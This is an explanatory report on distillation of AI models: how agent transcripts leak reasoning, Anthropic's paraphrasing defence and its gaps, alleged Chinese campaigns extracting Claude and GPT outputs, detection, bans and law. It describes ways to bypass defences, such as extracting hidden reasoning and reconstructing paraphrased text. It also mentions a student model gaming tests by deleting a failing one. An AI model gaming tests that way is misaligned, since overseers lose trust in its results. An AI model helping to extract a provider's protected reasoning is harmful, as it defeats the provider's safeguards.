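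This protection has gaps. If the agent needs a database or an internal service that the customer won't move, the customer can log every request the agent sends to it. The customer also wrote the tests, and a test could save a copy of the code each time the agent runs it. Those copies would reveal the abandoned fix at step 5. The seller can prevent these leaks by cutting off network access and returning only the files that the task called for, but that would rule out many ordinary jobs.

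Customers have their own reasons to want to see an agent's steps. A company that lets an agent change its software may need to approve risky commands beforehand or find out afterwards why something broke. If a hosted agent returns only the result, the company has to trust that result or review it without the history.

### Paraphrasing the text between commands

The seller of a local agent can still alter the text that the agent writes between commands, which Anthropic calls connector text, because no machine has to execute it. The sentences at step 6 are an example, and they connect the failed tests to the next command. If the seller hides the model's reasoning but leaves these sentences unaltered, a student can still learn much of the reasoning from them.

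Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the defence in section 5.1.1. According to ai.rud.is, text of 50 to 500 tokens goes to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which paraphrases it more briefly. The passage at step 6 is about 75 tokens, so the shop might see only "Moving the fix into the report code." A remark of 30 tokens would pass through unchanged. The upper limit is presumably there so that longer explanations the customer asked for are not shortened.

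The agent itself still needs its full diagnosis at the next step. *Security Deep Dive*, an unsigned blog post about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, quotes a source code comment according to which the API holds back the text, summarizes it, and returns the summary with a cryptographic signature that lets the server restore the original on later turns. The post also quotes a note that only Anthropic's staff had the feature while the company measured its effect on response times and capacity. Some delay is hard to avoid because the server can't summarize a passage until it is complete.

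Anthropic measured the effect of the defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production service and testing them on agentic tasks. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the uplift from fine-tuning in coding and offensive hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This may be because the biology tasks depend more on factual knowledge. The 2023 imitation experiments showed that student models gain little factual knowledge from fine-tuning, so there may have been less uplift to remove.

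The test is more realistic than most academic ones because it uses the kind of material a rival would collect. But it may overstate the protection, because Javaheri and colleagues found that students trained on summaries can largely catch up after reinforcement learning. A rival might also adapt by reconstructing the missing text from the summaries, or by asking the agent to keep detailed notes in a file. Such notes are part of the work, and many honest customers want them. Anthropic described its defences as "not yet highly robust" to deliberate bypass.

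When the report came out, the paraphrasing applied only to Claude Fable 5, so a rival could still buy unparaphrased text from older Claude models. A bug had also weakened the paraphrasing for a few days after launch on one of the platforms where Anthropic offers the model. Starting with Fable 5 still made sense, because it has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation due to its hacking ability.

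How reassuring this is also depends on Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, which requires roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real gain on high-risk agentic tests. The first condition would exclude a rival that improved its model with 2,000 well-chosen transcripts, even though s1 needed only 1,000 reasoning traces. The second condition makes more sense, because transcripts that don't improve a rival's model do no damage.

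In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported further progress, with early evidence suggesting that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. The protection this gives depends on the size of the campaign. One that would have collected a million transcripts would still get between 10,000 and 100,000, enough to meet the volume threshold. The figure also measures how much data rivals get, not how much their models improve with it, so it can't be compared directly with the August results.

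OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, likewise combines protection of individual responses with efforts to find and disrupt coordinated campaigns. It singles out exact reasoning traces as important to protect for cybersecurity. Neither company's approach can remove a local agent's commands. Better defences also make stealing the model's parameters more attractive, a trade-off that Anthropic's August report acknowledges, according to ai.rud.is.

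### How many trajectories a student needs

Researchers have trained coding agents on as few as about a thousand trajectories and as many as hundreds of thousands. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), at the upper end, provides more than 200,000 in nine programming languages. A student trained on these trajectories resolved 61.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real faults in open-source software. It resolved 57.1% on a version with several programming languages and 36.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. These final scores include whatever the student could already do before this training.

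The teachers were MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, two openly available Chinese models. A rival can therefore get a dataset 20 times as large as Anthropic's volume threshold without sending Claude any requests. This free data is the baseline for measuring any uplift from Claude's transcripts. If MiniMax trained on Claude's output, as Anthropic alleges, the baseline may already include some of Claude's skill, passed to the students through MiniMax's model.

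*SWE-Trail* (2026), a study of how to collect better trajectories, uses far fewer. It compares training sets of 1,500 coding trajectories each, using a student with 124 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token. It keeps everything else the same and trains three copies of the student on each set, all from the same starting point, because two training runs on identical data can end with different scores. Even with only 1,500 examples, each run used 128 processors, so training requires substantial computing power on top of the work of collecting trajectories.

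*SWE-Trail* keeps every trajectory, including those that don't solve the problem. *RepoEviAgent* has its teacher make four attempts at each question and keeps only those that meet every essential criterion. If a quarter of attempts passed, 1,500 usable trajectories would take 6,000 attempts. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, writes the long trajectories, and Claude Opus 4.6 only judges them. Paraphrasing the text between commands wouldn't affect this use of Claude, because *RepoEviAgent* needs only its verdicts.

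The number of trajectories needed also depends on which agent produced them. An agent that solves more tasks is not necessarily easier to learn from, just as student models learned more mathematics from QwQ-32B's reasoning than from that of R1, a stronger model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* isolates this effect by using only tasks that all four of its teachers solved, so any difference between students must come from how the teachers worked. But this leaves out successful runs on tasks that no free model can complete, which are what a rival would most want from the best commercial agent.

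It is less clear whether a student could learn enough from commands alone. A student can learn some commands without seeing the reasoning behind them, such as opening the export module after two export tests fail. The decision to undo the change and convert the time elsewhere is harder to learn this way, because it depends on a diagnosis that appears in neither the command nor the test output. Agents that act by writing short programs probably reveal more, since the programs show how they divided up the problem.

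Anthropic's fine-tuning test is the most direct evidence. Uplift in coding fell clearly when its defences shortened the text around the commands but left the commands intact. Students evidently learn a good deal from that text, but we can't tell from this result how much they would learn without any text. *Open-SWE-Traces* similarly attributes its results to explicit reasoning combined with good records of behaviour.

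### Why long tasks are harder to imitate

If a student takes the right step 99% of the time and can't recover from a wrong one, its chance of finishing a task of $T$ steps is $0.99^T$.

| Chance of a correct step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

To finish a 250-step task 80% of the time, the student could make only about one mistake in 1,100 steps. A student that looks almost as good as its teacher on single steps can therefore be useless on long tasks.

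Agents can recover from some mistakes, but imitating a teacher prepares them badly for this. For example, a student might run the tests from the wrong folder and get an error message that the teacher never saw, because the teacher always used the right folder. Nothing in the training data shows what to do next, so the student is more likely to make another mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* points out that this can happen even when the training set contains many successful runs.

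In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. If the chance of a first mistake at each step is $\varepsilon$, and a mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ this gives 0.55 wrong steps in a task of 10 steps and 2.1 in a task of 20. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

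More trajectories from the teacher lower $\varepsilon$, but they add few of the situations that only a less capable student gets into. Keeping only successful runs can make this gap worse by removing some of the teacher's own mistakes. The problem is milder for chat answers. A student can still go wrong partway through a solution, but an agent's mistakes also change the files it is working on and the observations it gets back.

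A rival that still has access to the teacher can get help with these situations. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), the student first imitates complete runs that ended in a correct answer. Without this stage, it would fail at once and leave the teacher nothing useful to correct. The student then attempts tasks itself and the teacher corrects single steps, so the training data includes the student's own mistakes.

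Correcting a student's attempts need not take more requests than ordinary distillation. Performing a 50-step task takes about 50 calls to the teacher model, and so does correcting every step of a student's 50-step attempt. But the rival needs access to the teacher throughout training, so the corrections stop if the seller closes the rival's accounts halfway. With stored trajectories, the rival could continue training and reuse them for its next model.

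### Practice in the same environments

Reinforcement learning deals with the student's mistakes without a teacher. The rival can let its student attempt the shop's task 16 times and reward the attempts that pass the tests. If the student often starts in the wrong folder, the attempts in which it notices and moves to the right one will tend to pass, so it learns to do that.

Such training still needs some successes to start with. If the student gets 85% of steps right and can't recover from a wrong one, it completes a 50-step task about once in 3,400 attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is only 0.5%. At 95% per step, it completes the task 8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 16 rises to 72%. A set of trajectories that lifts the student from 85% to 95% would therefore let it learn from practice, even though it would still fail most 50-step tasks.

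However, practice with long tasks takes a lot of computation. Sixteen attempts at one 50-step task require calling the student model 800 times and running 800 commands, and each attempt ends with a single result that doesn't show which step went wrong. A student may also learn to cheat on the tests, for instance by deleting the one that fails.

The rival also needs the environments, meaning programs with real faults, everything required to run them, and tests that check whether a fix works. A trajectory shows what the teacher typed and what came back, but doesn't include a working copy of the computer it used. A rival that runs a local agent on its own tasks already has the environments, because it had to build them to collect the trajectories. Someone who buys or steals other people's transcripts can train a model to imitate them, but doesn't get the environments the model would need for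 practice.

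## The Chinese distillation campaigns against American models

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of violating the sellers' terms by training their models on the output of American ones. The largest alleged campaign involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. That is more than a hundred times the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it mostly can't see what customers do with the text afterwards, so the evidence that the campaigns took place is much stronger than the evidence of how much they improved Chinese models.

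### What Anthropic counted

In its February statement, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of them, Moonshot for about one fifth, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. MiniMax targeted coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek collected reasoning, had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards, and asked it for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions.

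Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so this use broke its rules whatever its purpose. The company compared network addresses and request metadata to work out who was behind the accounts. In some cases, other firms had seen the same customers. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic described the evidence without publishing it.

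The evidence of the campaigns' purpose is more circumstantial. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted the company's public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers switch to better models too, but they don't usually send huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few skills, as Anthropic says it saw.

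Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies. The newly named companies included Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, and the phone maker Xiaomi. All the counts are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
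| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them Alibaba's. That is nearly 12 times the February total. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have passed its February count in just over four hours.

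Many articles give a much lower number for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That number comes from an earlier Anthropic accusation covering 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the 151 million and can't be added to it. Exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day in the earlier count and 1.6 million in the later one, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Alibaba's use may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have later linked more of the traffic to Alibaba.

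According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which models Alibaba trained on this text. It may have learned some of this from the engineering work that customers did with Claude. SenseTime, another of the seven, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning.

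The totals mix several kinds of use. Zhipu sent more than 3 million of its exchanges in ten days, mostly to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges answered questions from Moonshot's own customers. The number of usable training examples is therefore smaller than the number of exchanges, perhaps much smaller.

### The trade in recorded conversations

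A company can also get Claude's output without querying Claude itself. Businesses that resell access to American models often keep their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts for its training data. Anthropic also links MiniMax to a resale service of this kind. It infers from indirect evidence that the service's purpose is to collect conversations, because the service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own.

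Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed customer requests to Claude, returned its answers to customers who thought they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then ran their saved sessions through Claude to produce training data.

These conversations have an advantage over the ones Vicuna's developers found on ShareGPT because most come from people doing paid work. Many are programmers using coding agents, so the conversations contain the long practical tasks that AI developers now want their models to learn. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi also had Claude rebuild programmers' environments from the transcripts. If the rebuilt environments work well enough, a rival can use them to train its own model with RL, as well as training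 it to imitate the transcripts.

This practice exposes customers' private data. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in the sessions that Chinese developers had sent it, along with working credentials for a Russian government database. Most of these people probably did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

### The government's accusations

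In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5. He gave no details of how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 at the latest and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

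The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". It bases this claim on the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can use distillation heavily without depending on it, and the advisory's opening sections give no measurements of how much any model gained from it.

Some details are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek drew training data for R1 and V3 from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Later updates to R1 and V3 could explain part of the list, but it also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free. The agencies may have good intelligence behind their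 conclusions, but whoever compiled the lists seems not to have separated the serious cases from the trivial ones.

It is also hard to check the claim, repeated in the advisory, that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. Fable's developer, Anthropic, reported only one distillation case that involved Fable or its more restricted sibling, Mythos. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. Anthropic's account of Moonshot is mainly about Opus.

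OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company said that in early July it first observed an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It connected part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the connection.

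### What the companies and Beijing reply

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment in July, and it says on its website that Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba did not answer Reuters in November. DeepSeek's R1 paper attributed the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data to ordinary web pages.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where there had been theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official familiar with the talks.

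That reply doesn't address the main complaint, because Anthropic and OpenAI also call distillation a legitimate technique. They object to customers who use false accounts and break the terms of service to build a competing product. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

### How much text this amounts to

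Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, based his estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot's February totals on an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He compares that total with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build. By his estimate, the two companies collected 7 to 20 times as much. He thinks that is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training, and that a tenfold increase on Olmo's dataset would be quite reasonable.

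On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is closer to the size of a pretraining dataset than of a fine-tuning one, and it is probably a large overestimate. An agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The finished record has 50,000 tokens, but the 50 requests together contain

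$$1{,}000 \times (1+2+\dots+50) = 1{,}275{,}000$$

or about 25,000 per exchange, the top of Lambert's range. Only 1,000 of those are new. If all of MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges were like this, they would hold about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly less than Olmo 3's dataset. Lambert doesn't say whether his figure includes repeated text.

Counting tasks avoids the problem. At 50 exchanges per task, 151 million exchanges would be 3 million agent trajectories, 15 times as many as in Open-SWE-Traces. Even if Alibaba threw most of them away, it would have far more than any published experiment has used.

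Small campaigns can matter too. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as a minor experiment, probably run by a small team, that would have a negligible effect on its next model. By his assumption, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into the smaller Qwen models, which improved greatly. But the Qwen models were much weaker than R1. DeepSeek's own models in early 2026 were not that far behind the American models, so the same amount of text would have taught them less.

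### How much the campaigns helped

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's view supports tighter controls and the other view gives the Chinese industry more credit.

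Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that distillation from American models is common and that researchers often publish openly about it. In one project from November 2024, a university team took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the team pays for one expensive answer and can reuse it as often as it likes. These are mostly modest projects, though, and they reveal little about what made the leading Chinese models good.

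In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial even to the later stages of the accused companies' training. One reason is that each company still has to work out how to fit another model's outputs into its own training, which he considers a research problem in itself. He also thinks Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are because they pay more attention to benchmarks. Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research center and used to sit on OpenAI's board, reached a similar conclusion in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, she said there was strong evidence of distillation. In her view, it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies keep up.

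Both made these judgements before Anthropic published the September figures. They may have been right about the models they had in mind, but a company that sends up to 3 million requests a day presumably gets something valuable from them. In a legal commentary from July, Sokhansanj (2026) argued that DeepSeek's few exchanges showed how well a Chinese company could do with limited distillation. DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges that same month weaken this argument for its future models, but they can't explain the models it had already released.

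Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to quantify the benefit of distillation. It notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with a tenth of the computing power could try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distill the leaders' models by training on their outputs. Epoch expects little relative gain from the first two, because richer companies can also invent and copy, while distillation mainly helps companies that are behind.

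Epoch admits that its evidence for the size of that help is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, they gained as much on mathematics as they would have from at least a hundred times the pretraining compute, but on science questions the equivalent was only several times. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across many benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch concludes that distillation can probably cut the computing power needed by a factor of several, but not by ten. If the factor were four, say, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would compete as if it had 40%, which is a large gain from a product anyone can buy but would still leave the company behind.

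The timing of Chinese progress doesn't show how much distillation contributed to it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index combining more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

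Most of the narrowing therefore took place before or just after the earliest campaigns that the US agencies describe. The gap widened during 2025, when the agencies say several more companies joined in. This counts against the idea that distillation drives Chinese progress but doesn't refute it, because Chinese companies may have distilled earlier without anyone reporting it, and the gap might have widened faster without distillation. SCSP takes the campaigns very seriously but also warns that "Convergence does not establish causation."

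The sellers ran the most relevant tests themselves. Anthropic says that distilling from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected significantly improved agentic work, coding and reasoning. It also found that a distilled model can become better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even if the transcripts contain little about them. OpenAI trained some copies of a model on exact reasoning traces and others on the summaries and answers that customers see. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, the copies trained on the traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

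Given these results, the campaigns were probably of some use. However, Anthropic has not published scores for its experiments on the kind of material the campaigns collected, and the Chinese companies could instead have trained on one another's open models or run more RL. On present evidence, the campaigns seem to have been one important factor among several, and they probably mattered more for agentic skills than for mathematics, where good free teacher models already existed.

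### Data that would settle it

The best evidence would be the Chinese companies' training records, showing how much of each dataset came from American models and what happened when researchers left that data out. A careful developer runs such comparisons to decide which data to keep, but none of the accused companies has any reason to publish theirs.

Anthropic could estimate part of the campaigns' effect without the accused companies' help, because it has its own copy of most of the exchanges. It could train one copy of an open model from one of those companies on the recorded exchanges, and a second copy on outputs from the best freely available model at the same cost. Both copies would then need the same amount of RL, since Javaheri and colleagues found that RL can change which training material looks useful. The difference between the two copies would be a direct estimate of what Claude's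 output was worth, but it would not show how skilfully Alibaba or Moonshot had used the material.

Another test would require Anthropic to publish the dates on which it cut off each company. Outsiders could then check whether that company's later models improved more slowly at agentic work than those of companies that had kept their access. The result would be suggestive at best, because there are only a handful of companies and some of them returned through other accounts.

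Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study distillation before Congress passes strict laws. The center could find out whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether the student loses the teacher's safeguards, and whether open models would have given the same uplift. The last question matters most for policy, because blocking access to Claude would achieve little if an open model teaches a skill equally well.

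### Detection and identity checks

A single request from a distillation campaign usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and tries to link the accounts to one organization so that it can ban them together.

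Providers need to look for links between accounts because even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers when it judges each account separately. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and that a detector catches 99% of those accounts but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 990 campaign accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than nine in ten bans would be mistakes. Evidence that 200 accounts act together makes an innocent explanation much less likely than anything in a single account's requests does.

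OpenAI also bans whole networks of linked accounts. Since the summer it has removed between several thousand and tens of thousands of these accounts a week, 新智元 reports. It has also made its models more resistant to attempts to extract their reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, these attempts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

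The bans may not achieve much. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Bans still interrupt collection and raise its cost, but the collector keeps any text it has already saved.

Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it suspects a customer of reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans customers who don't provide it. In February it tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups. These checks can do little about the trade in recorded conversations, because the person using Claude may be a real programmer doing their job.

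Toner warned the Senate that stricter detection would also catch legitimate activity and hinder ordinary business. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make false positives harder to notice. A wrongly suspected customer may never find out why their answers are slightly worse, whereas they could complain about a ban. The agencies also recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers share information, which carries less of this risk and which Toner supports too.

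### Breach of contract or theft

OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids such use without permission. Companies rarely enforced these terms before the Chinese campaigns. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* identifies only one prominent earlier case in which a seller restricted a corporate customer's accounts. American companies also break the terms. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk first answered that AI companies generally distil one another, then conceded that xAI had "partly" done so.

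Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He would call the campaigns jailbreaking or abuse, because they differ from ordinary distillation in how the companies got access and extracted hidden reasoning. He fears that the phrase will discredit distillation, which academics and small companies rely on. Critics can also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, since the developers trained their own models on other people's writing and face lawsuits over it.

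Sokhansanj reviews the laws that might treat distillation as theft and finds that none fits well. Copyright protects works with a human author, so a model's output usually doesn't qualify. Copyright does cover the software behind the model, but a distiller never copies it. Patents protect inventions, but a distiller can imitate a model's answers without using the patented method.

Trade secret law comes closer. It protects valuable information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret when anyone with an account can get them. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a US appeals court did allow a claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that were individually public, but that case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software. Sokhansanj accepted that the argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning,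 but wrote in July that there was no evidence they had. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that distillers did obtain it. No court has considered their claims yet, but the case for calling at least some of the campaigns theft is stronger now than it was in July.

Computer crime law may be more useful. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms generally does not violate the Act, because the law covers which parts of a system someone may enter, not what they do with the information. A company that returns under false names after losing its access has a weaker defence. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website. Under this approach, the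 offence is the unauthorized access, and training on the output remains a matter of contract.

The White House considers existing laws inadequate, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would go further, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April without objection. It would create a public list of companies that had improperly distilled American models and allow sanctions against them. Critics quoted in the report say the bill relies too much on terms of service, which private companies write and can change at any time, and requires too little evidence before the government names a company. They want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

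Lambert worries more about side effects. He argues that if legal risk made American companies and universities stop using Chinese open models, they would have no immediate substitute, and building one would take more than six months. The Chinese companies would probably keep distilling anyway. Congress had not passed the bill by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. OpenAI called for legislation and tighter export controls the same month.

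Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides presented a second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organizations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-model developers depend on. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost. That is a saving of at least tenfold, which is more than Epoch AI thinks likely.

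## Finished code and mathematical proofs

The buyer of a finished program or proof gets no access to the model that made it. But a proof has to justify every step, and people can read source code, so both come with much of their own explanation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published hundreds of new proofs, most of them by models that no customer could use, so rivals had only the results to learn from.

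### Two proofs from Anthropic

The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of proved mathematics, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

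The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a linear way. An operator has an invariant subspace if it maps some smaller part of the space, such as a line or a plane, into itself. Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has one, but nobody knew whether the same was true for infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which matter most to mathematical physics. On 2 December Anthropic published an operator on such a space, found by an internal Claude model, that has no invariant subspace (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026).

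| Release | Lean code | Explanation that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | about 17 million lines | A four-page announcement |
| The same theorems, 25 November | about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a readable edition | The same announcement |
| Invariant subspace problem, 2 December | 3,753 lines | A five-page paper |

### Knowing that a proof exists

A rival who sees a proof learns at least that the problem is solvable and whether the statement is true. This is at most a few bits of information, but it can save years of work. In 2023 the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed to have proved that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). A team that believed them would have looked for a simpler proof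 of a false statement.

News of a success also changes what people think is worth trying. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. It also reports that Claude, when asked, gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. After the announcement, the odds on a betting market that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, but a company deciding how much computing power to spend on hard mathematics would surely have revised its plans too.

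Something similar may have happened in May, when OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Anthropic employees soon said that Claude Mythos could also solve the problem, according to Developments Today's *Another claimed AI math breakthrough arrives fast*. This is weak evidence, because it comes from social media posts and because a conjecture is easier to disprove once it is known to be false.

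### The key idea

A rival can also take the main idea of a proof and use it elsewhere. The invariant subspace paper gives an example. In October, OpenAI published an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the given one maps it into itself. This result was weaker because such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces. Claude was already working on the harder problem when it read OpenAI's construction on 5 November, and it had its proof on 14 November. Both constructions build the operator from blocks. OpenAI's separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator, while Claude's couples copies of the same block through small perturbations.

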